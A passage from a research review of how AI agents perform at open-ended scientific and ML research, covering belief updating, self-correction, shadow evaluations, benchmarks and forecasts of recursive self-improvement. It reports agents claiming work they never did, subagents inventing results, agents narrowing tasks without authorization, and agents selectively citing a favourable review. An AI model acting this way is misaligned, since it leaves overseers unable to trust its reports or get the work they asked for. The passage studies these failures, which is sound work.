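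Reversing the evidence is a better test of whether agents update their beliefs. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs. In some of the other runs, they may have had good reason not to, since someone who is 99% sure of a textbook fact should doubt a dataset that contradicts it. But in most of the runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the evidence only slightly more often (67%) when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary.

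Prior knowledge seems to cause much of the problem. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyze the data well enough, but were less likely to trust it when they recognized the genes. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three Claude models, followed reversed evidence more often (72%) than Opus 5.5 did (59%), although 18 questions are too few to show that stronger models are generally worse at this.

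The agents in this biology study could not collect new data, so it does not show whether they would choose a better next experiment. The conflict between data and prior knowledge probably occurs in machine learning too. An agent that has read many papers in which a popular technique helps may discount an ablation in which the technique does not help. A team could guard against this by labeling the versions with and without the technique "A" and "B" until the agent has interpreted the scores. The problem should be smaller for a new component that has no reputation.

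### Agents that corrected their own claims

The best evidence that agents do change their minds in machine learning comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026), a twelve-week study of 936 agents. Thirty-five human laboratories ran the agents, which posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). Most of their experiments trained or examined open language models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

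In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. In a later case, an agent audited its own submission shortly after another agent had warned of gaps between code and claims. It found that the benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so it withdrew the paper.

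These cases show that agents can correct themselves without a person telling them to, but not how often they do so when they should. Maier does not report how many of the other 42 agents had made a claim that needed correcting. The first laboratory also used a structured process for replicating results, and agents' papers did better than human preprints in a blind comparison only because of that laboratory's papers. Agents elsewhere may therefore have corrected themselves less often.

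Several differences could explain the contrast with Ríos-García and colleagues' results. Their agents ran on older models, worked alone, and had only 20 to 40 model calls per task. The agents in the larger study had weeks to work, and other agents could read their claims and check their code.

The larger study also has examples of agents accepting a surprise too quickly. In one, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors from calls to a model and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. They would probably have found the fault by looking at a few of the failed outputs.

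Agents also drew overly strong conclusions from results that showed no clear effect. Of 552 abstracts reporting such results, 68% presented them as proof that there was no effect. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an effect exists, and its test would detect a real effect only 25% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result then has a probability of 0.75 if the effect exists and 0.95 if it does not, so the agent's confidence should fall only to 76%, which is far too high to conclude that there is no effect.

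### Whether agents lack the habit of doubting themselves

People also tend to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and tested sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so Wason said yes to every such set. To discover their mistake, they needed to try a set that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3. Only 6 of the 29 students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

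Confirming tests can still be useful, because if a guess is too broad, a set that fits the guess may break the actual rule. But a researcher who only runs the full method on more datasets is in the same position as Wason's students. Good scores would support her belief that the method works without showing whether the component is responsible.

So people share agents' reluctance to test their beliefs. Neither Ríos-García and colleagues nor Zhang and Li gave their tasks to people, so their studies don't show whether agents are worse. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compares models with human scientists, using ideas that the models generated from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) unless prompted, while the scientists did so more freely.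 This suggests that models are less inclined to question whether an effect is real, but the study examined how they generate ideas, not how they respond to results.

Bisht and colleagues argue that models don't learn when to give up a hypothesis because they are trained on published papers, which describe conclusions and leave out most of the failed experiments and abandoned ideas. They cite a 2025 study in which language models could extend known results in simulated research but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They also draw on the results of Ríos-García and colleagues, and the two papers have two authors in common.

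The argument is plausible but incomplete, because models learn from more than papers. They also practice on programming tasks, and debugging largely consists of forming a hypothesis about a fault, testing it and dropping it if it is wrong. But when a debugging hypothesis is wrong, the program often crashes or fails a test. When a gain remains after an ablation removes its supposed cause, there is no error message, so the agent has to notice that something is wrong.

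If agents are able to question a result but lack the habit, they should do better when prompted to. Some evidence supports this. The agent that tested embeddings reached the right conclusion once a reviewer objected, and Zhang and Li found a similar effect in language models that graded the agents' work. With ordinary instructions, an Opus 5.5 judge scored an agent that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. When the instructions added that matching the reference answer was not enough, the judge did so 83% of the time.

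Instructions don't fully solve the problem, because the agents in ResearchArena often failed to run ablations they had planned, and the embeddings agent broke a rule it had written itself. Ríos-García and colleagues propose training models on how they reason as well as on their final answers, but none of these studies tested such training. A reward for changing beliefs could teach agents to propose weak hypotheses just to abandon them. It might work better to have agents state the probability of each outcome before a run and reward them for accurate probabilities, because an agent that held on to a false belief would keep losing points.

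## Changing the plan of a whole research project

An agent can correct a false claim within hours and still spend a week on a project that will never answer its research question. To save the project, it has to give up work it has already done, return to the original question and try another approach while it still has time and money. This is called project-level backtracking, as distinct from local backtracking, in which the agent reruns an experiment or adds a check.

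### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Conference reviews are a much noisier measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

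Both papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The first is about whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The goal of the second was an alarm for tabular foundation models, which make predictions about a new table from labeled examples without retraining. When the data change, these models can become less accurate without any visible sign. The alarm had to go off only when accuracy drops, and it had to use a property specific to these models.

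The agents were powered by Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate GPU budget, internet access and six days, including a 24-hour extension. They could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed drafts and saw only the finished PDF. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

In pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, agents committed to an approach too early. The researchers therefore told later agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

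The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper scored 1, the lowest possible score.

### The personas agent

The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two, ending its exploration after five hours.

The agent set out to show that training a trait into a model also changes behavior it was not trained on. An early test found no such effect, so it made this negative result its finding. It reproduced the result on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about 7 GPU hours per seed.

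These repeats probably added little. The agent had trained traits such as "formal" and "cheerful" into the models and then looked for harmful behavior. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, largely blamed the small, hand-written training texts for the lack of harmful behavior. Such behavior is hard to produce even on purpose. If the setup could not have produced it whether or not traits transfer, the run yielded almost no information. The agent needed a positive control, such as a model known to behave harmfully, to show that its test could detect such behavior.

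The first AI review gave the draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer asked for. Using the same training budget, it also tested a rival method that steers a model's internal signals instead of changing its weights. This proper control overturned the paper's main claim. The agent accepted the result but continued the project. During the extension, it spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed. It then recorded the negative result and ended the project with hours still left.

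### The tabular-model agent

The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It concluded that the models' internal signals offered no advantage for detecting a drop in accuracy, and wrote a negative-results paper.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general conclusion "a huge leap". But he also wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried do not work. The agent may therefore have been right to reject them, and its mistake was to stop looking for others.

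Small tests make it easy to reject a good idea. Suppose two of six approaches would work, and a small test recognizes a working approach only 25% of the time. The agent then has a 56% chance (0.75²) of rejecting both good approaches. If the test recognized a working approach 80% of the time, the chance would be 4%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so hasty rejections left them with their weakest.

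The agent also chose its data poorly. It started with real tables that it altered artificially, and used naturally shifted data only in its final experiments. The paper proposed an alarm based on the model's predictions alone, which beat two published methods on the artificial changes. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on natural ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An early run on naturally shifted data could have revealed this weakness while the agent still had days to address it.

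### Reviews that led to caveats

The agents were warned repeatedly by their own reviewing subagents, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The final self-reviews also raised many of the authors' objections.

| Paper | Author's objection | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and unusually easy to separate |
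| Personas | Counting words typical of a trait may be a circular measure | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personas | The training data are small and poorly justified | Finding no harmful actions after training on a harmless tone is almost true by definition |
| Tabular | A few failed signals cannot rule out all others | Six hand-designed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
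| Tabular | The validation is insufficient | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods instead of the released code |

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The tabular agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject", without changing its approach. A caveat about six statistics makes the conclusion more accurate, but the agent could get closer to a working alarm only by testing a seventh. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

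One reason is that the reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The researchers also considered the verdicts too mild because they thought the papers deserved clear rejections. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that review in their final reports despite harsher verdicts from the other reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. But both papers in their study were bad, so it cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. If the reviewers would reject any paper, their reviews would not help an agent choose between two approaches.

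### Unspent and overspent budgets

The personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the tabular agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. Before receiving the extension, the tabular agent declared its work finished with 3.5 hours left.

Starting over would have used little of the tabular agent's remaining time. Suppose, for illustration, that a new approach takes 24 hours to test properly and has a 15% chance of working. After its first 14 hours, the agent had time for four such attempts, which would have given it a 48% chance of at least one success. Even a much lower chance would have been better than continuing to polish a paper that the agent's own reviewer kept rejecting.

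Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people who work far more slowly. The agents could also start again by giving a subagent the original question without any record of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

To check whether the problem came from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it with a new review of its draft. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when most of its credits were gone.

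The result was still underpowered and contained no new contribution, but GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a real dataset that had shifted over time or between settings, which addressed one of the earlier agent's main faults. The repeat run makes it less likely that the failures came from one scaffold, though Kirgis and colleagues put less effort into adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

### What the agents did well

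The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing GPU machines and collected reviews by email. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw, which people had to patch. Before the runs, most collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in the personas project's finding that a model trained on the style of harmful answers did not become broadly harmful. Survey respondents had given the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance of a more modest success such as impressing a reviewer.

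Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a good grade by hiding or misrepresenting results. The agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. In five cases, subagents invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught the problem each time. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents were able to question individual results, but they did not question the project as a whole in the same way.

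### How much two rejections show

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Any such bias probably did not decide the outcome, because many of their objections concern specific experiments and the AI reviewers raised them too. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and other materials so that outsiders can check this.

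The requirement to produce a paper is a more serious problem. An agent that had found nothing worth publishing had to write a paper anyway, which may have pushed the tabular agent toward negative results. The requirement does not explain why that agent stopped looking for a positive result so early.

The human authors worked for months and used far more GPU time than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from a larger paper, with a compute budget based on the authors' estimates, and left much of that budget unused. But no researcher attempted the same question in six days, so a shadow evaluation shows only that the agents fell short of a conference standard, which a person might also have failed to meet in that time. In TasteVal, by contrast, people and models had equal budgets.

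The results also depended on judgments by the researchers who ran the study. In their essay about it, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They want future core teams to include people who disagree with them.

Stronger models have appeared since. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier in TasteVal is almost three times that of Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they don't seem to have published any results by early December 2026.

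### Open problems with a stated standard

*Into the Unknown* provides newer evidence, mostly from outside machine learning. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and scientific machine learning. They also listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. About half of the follow-ups were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

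Unlike in the shadow evaluations, agents in the benchmark received all the conditions in advance and had no time limit. If an agent stopped, the researchers could relaunch it up to five times so that it could assess and improve its work. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition. The table gives the results for six of the agents. An integrity check covers faults such as claiming work the agent never did.

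| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers that passed every integrity check (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 |
| Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 |

The total of zero understates the agents' performance, because one missing record was enough to fail a paper. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan or logs for each seed, while 83 missed the scientific targets. Newer models also did better, with Opus 5.5 meeting 80% of the research conditions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8.

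The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions to see why agents stopped short. Besides the lenient self-checks mentioned earlier, they found that agents backtracked too little in 34 submissions and narrowed the task without authorization in 21. They counted an agent as backtracking too little if it noticed that it had missed a requirement and then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution.

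In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its target for data efficiency and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. The agent then wrote the paper, although it had no deadline and could have tried another method.

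Sometimes an agent failed to detect that it had not carried out its whole plan. Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from that program's list of runs instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Each later review relied on the same checker.

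Narrowing a project can be good practice, such as when an early result makes half of the planned runs pointless. The researchers counted it as a failure because agents replaced required work, without permission, with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a smaller goal. A person who reads only the agent's paper may not realize that it answers an easier question than the one she asked.

In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 claimed work it had not completed in nine of its 15 papers, so it appears less honest there than in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent in the shadow evaluations to double-check its subagents' work, which may have prevented such claims. They also examined only a few runs, while *Into the Unknown* used an AI judge with a detailed list of faults.

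### Epoch AI's own research tasks

Agents have similar problems on smaller jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

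The models proposed promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A pilot is meant to find such faults before the main experiment, so this mistake could have misdirected the whole project.

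A further round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

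The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could help explain why they rely on first attempts, since an agent that overrates its draft has little reason to start again. However, the employee standard is strict, and an output that meets 82% of the requirements could still save a researcher time.

### The missing score, the length or the judgment

A lack of general ability cannot explain why Opus 4.8 failed in the shadow evaluations. The same model roughly matched the best experts' final scores in TasteVal, and teams of Opus 4.8 agents found methods that beat researchers' best proposals for fixing alignment failures.

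The length of the project explains only part of the contrast. The agents in the weak-to-strong study also worked for five days and did very well on a problem with a score. Kirgis and colleagues had previously had OpenClaw, running the older Opus 4.6, build and publish an iPhone app without help. In the shadow evaluations, the most damaging decisions came early, in the first five and fourteen hours. Length better explains the rules the agents forgot later. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

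The missing score probably matters more. An agent can use a score to tell that an approach has failed and whether its replacement is better, but a series of "Weak Rejects" gives it much less guidance. When Sherburn and Jaffe withheld the metric in TasteVal, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the estimate was uncertain. TasteVal also prevents a Researcher from stopping before its budget runs out, so a model cannot fail by giving up early. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced a weak paper even with a loop that restarted it, so forcing an agent to continue is not enough.

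Agents can also do badly when success is measurable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of GPU time. The test used only one human technique, so it may have been an unusually hard case, but the result suggests that needing a new idea is part of the difficulty. A NeurIPS paper also needs an original contribution, whereas TasteVal's Researchers could succeed by combining known methods.

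Poor judgment best explains the agents' early decisions. The agents had to decide for themselves which data would be convincing and how large a test they needed before rejecting an idea, and they chose badly on both. Their reviewers later identified many of these flaws, so the agents had access to the relevant knowledge but failed to see which flaws were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some attribute the failure to a lack of creativity, and others to faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

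It is hard to tell how much of the agents' difficulty comes from poor judgment and how much from the missing score, because an agent with a good score doesn't have to make many of these judgments itself. In TasteVal, for example, someone had already decided which documents a language model should predict well. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same open question with and without a score, the same budget, and the option to report that they found nothing. Comparing the agents with a group of people given the same six days would show how much of the remaining difficulty is particular to agents.

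## What experiment choice means for forecasts of AI progress

Agents that fail at open-ended projects may still speed up AI research by choosing good experiments on problems that people have already defined. This matters for forecasts because coding agents alone don't shorten the time experiments take to run. If each experiment takes a week to code and a week to run, perfect coding agents can at most double the pace. To go faster, the laboratory has to get more GPUs or learn more from each experiment. A researcher who reaches the same result with half as many experiments has, in effect, doubled the laboratory's compute.

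### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built this argument into its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes three stages of AI progress. AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without people until it becomes superintelligent. Superintelligent here means much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's definition of research taste includes selecting experiments, learning from them, and setting research directions. TasteVal does not test the setting of research directions.

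In the model, taste has its own growth rate, which determines how much more AI learns from each experiment as it becomes more capable. Further coding improvements matter less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The speed of the last stage therefore depends heavily on how fast taste improves.

The model produces a "taste-only singularity" if AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of AI capabilities then takes less time than the one before from better taste alone, with no extra compute and no improvement in coding.

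Suppose one doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also lets the AI get twice as much out of each experiment, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes 6.75. If the AI gets only 1.2 times as much, the next two take 15 and 18.75 months, and progress slows.

### Putting TasteVal's estimate into the model

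Until TasteVal, forecasters had to set the growth rate of taste by judgment. Sherburn and Jaffe measured it instead, first comparing each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. The multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 points before. The parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting model, chose in August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points.

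| Result over 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Sherburn and Jaffe call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They depend on several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on TasteVal's tasks.
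- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The measurement is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had assumed. TasteVal's data therefore suggest faster growth in taste but do not rule out a value of 8.

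The result could reverse if the assumption about unmeasured parts is wrong. Suppose overall taste depends equally on the measured and unmeasured parts, so that doubling both doubles the total. If the unmeasured parts improved half as fast as the measured ones, overall taste would double every 6.1 points, which is still faster than Kokotajlo assumed. If the unmeasured parts did not improve at all, overall taste would double only every 9.2 points, and a taste-only singularity would become less likely than before. TASTE and the shadow evaluations suggest that models are weaker at judging what is worth doing, but they do not show how fast models are improving at it.

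Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues also supported the design of TasteVal, which may be why its results fit so easily into their model. Their involvement makes the benchmark a less independent check on the model's assumptions.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts, apparently for other reasons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

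Lifland and colleagues do not mention TasteVal in their summary of the update, and they name a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as the biggest single source of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

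One of the update's simpler methods extrapolates research taste in a straight line and predicts the same milestone for July or September 2027. Another keeps only the simulations of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speedup, which gives a median of February 2027. In the median case, these simulations put AI's taste in September 2026 at the level of a median researcher. This is lower than TasteVal's result, in which the best model beat the best expert, but TasteVal tests a narrower skill.

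METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup is better evidence than TasteVal that AI is speeding up real frontier research. It is weaker evidence about experiment choice, because the speedup could come from faster coding, better experiments or both.

### When research could sustain its own acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Their answer depends on a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

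They measure algorithms by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Tripling this efficiency adds about 7.1 ECI points. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the model assumes that they grow in proportion. For the loop to sustain itself, the 7.1 points must therefore triple research effort again:

required gain per ECI point = ln 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.154

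For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. They calculate this from a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over a period when its models gained 16 points (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

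In their calculation, a more capable model helps only by making each AI researcher better. They leave research taste to future work. Sherburn and Jaffe add it as a second benefit, because better taste also makes each unit of experimental compute go further. One doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point. This is almost the whole threshold, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments chosen by AI. The condition becomes:

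0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on AI researchers) > 0.154

Here γ is the value of one extra ECI point in an AI researcher, measured as the equivalent increase in the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The table shows how large γ would have to be under different budgets.

| Experiments | AI researchers | People | γ needed with TasteVal's estimate | γ needed without it |
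|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In a fully automated laboratory, none of these budgets sustains the loop at any plausible γ without better taste. If taste is better, a γ of about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers.

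The result is weaker if a third of the budget still goes to people, because a new model does not multiply what the laboratory gets for that money, and the other two thirds have to produce the whole gain. In that case, the loop sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending.

A third is a realistic figure, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. A laboratory that still spent this way would be well outside the range where the loop sustains itself. But spending is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

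The calculation also assumes that γ does not already include taste. If γ already reflects the benefit of more capable AI researchers choosing better experiments, adding 0.151 counts that benefit twice. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, 8.8 points per doubling, the 0.151 falls to 0.079. A fully automated laboratory that divided its budget equally would then need a γ of 0.23 instead of 0.16.

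### Running out of easy improvements

Both forecasts assume that taste will keep improving at its recent rate. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's "apple-picking" model of AI research, cited by both Cunningham and colleagues and TasteVal's paper, gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who picks apples twice as fast empties the lower branches sooner but still can't reach the higher ones. The model formalizes the idea that agents' contributions to improving algorithms may similarly hit diminishing returns quickly.

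The TasteVal results are consistent with this, since the models invented no new methods and their compute multipliers rose much faster than their final scores. If frontier progress depends on results that known methods can't produce, the compute multiplier could greatly overstate the benefit of better taste.

On the other hand, some of human researchers' rapid progress in AI surely came from carefully tuning and recombining existing methods, so agents could speed up a good deal of research before they ran out of easy improvements.

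Cunningham and colleagues show how such a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if its cost fell to zero, the total gain would only be twofold. Some parts also have a limit on how efficient they can become. For example, a program that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

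### Small tasks and parallel compute

Frontier research uses far more compute than TasteVal's single GPU and has results that are harder to measure. Sherburn and Jaffe rated their tasks at 7.5 on a 16-factor scale of messiness, about twice as messy as an older set of METR's tasks, but they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

Both forecasts use only the rate at which taste improves, so they would not change if easy tasks doubled every model's apparent taste. Sherburn and Jaffe found no sign that taste improves more slowly without a metric, since an older and a newer model lost similar shares of their efficiency when it was withheld. But they tested only two models on four tasks, so they could easily have missed a difference.

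Scale could be a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore work only in large training runs, and a Researcher with one GPU cannot test those. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms eventually stop helping unless training compute grows too. Better taste would then speed up progress for a while but could not sustain it alone.

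TasteVal also measures serial compute, while large laboratories run many experiments in parallel. A researcher who runs 40 one-hour experiments in sequence on one GPU can learn from each result before choosing the next run, which she can't do if she runs all 40 at once on 40 GPUs. Halving the time to a result may therefore be worth more than doubling the hardware. If a laboratory had to quadruple its GPUs to double its speed, a multiplier of 2 would be worth four times the hardware, and the 0.151 in the economic model would rise to about 0.30.

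Sherburn and Jaffe think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the serial one, which would make their estimate too cautious, but they did not test this. Choosing 40 experiments at once also relies more on forecasting results, because there is less chance to react to one result before choosing the next experiment, and models' forecasts have improved only slowly.

### Whether acceleration needs open-ended research

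The failures in the shadow evaluations would matter less to these forecasts if AI could accelerate its own development without doing open-ended research. Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop requires only the abilities needed to improve algorithms, and many algorithmic problems have a score, such as training speed or loss. They therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI improving quickly on tasks that are easy to check and more slowly on others. The acceleration could later spread to those other tasks, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

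METR's estimate supports the view that AI progress can accelerate somewhat before agents are good at open-ended research, since Anthropic seems to be progressing faster even though its agents still do such research badly. Self-sustaining acceleration would require more of agents. If people still have to choose the problems and decide whether a better score means a better model, they will continue to take up part of the research budget, and their time could become the bottleneck.

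ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, estimates how much this might matter using a model derived from the November update. It divides taste into judging whether a small-scale result will hold at large scale, which later runs can check, and judging whether the metric reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve equally fast, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in June 2027. If the second kind of judgment improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, not a measurement, but the comparison suggests that weak judgment about what to measure could delay a rapid acceleration by 20 months without preventing it.
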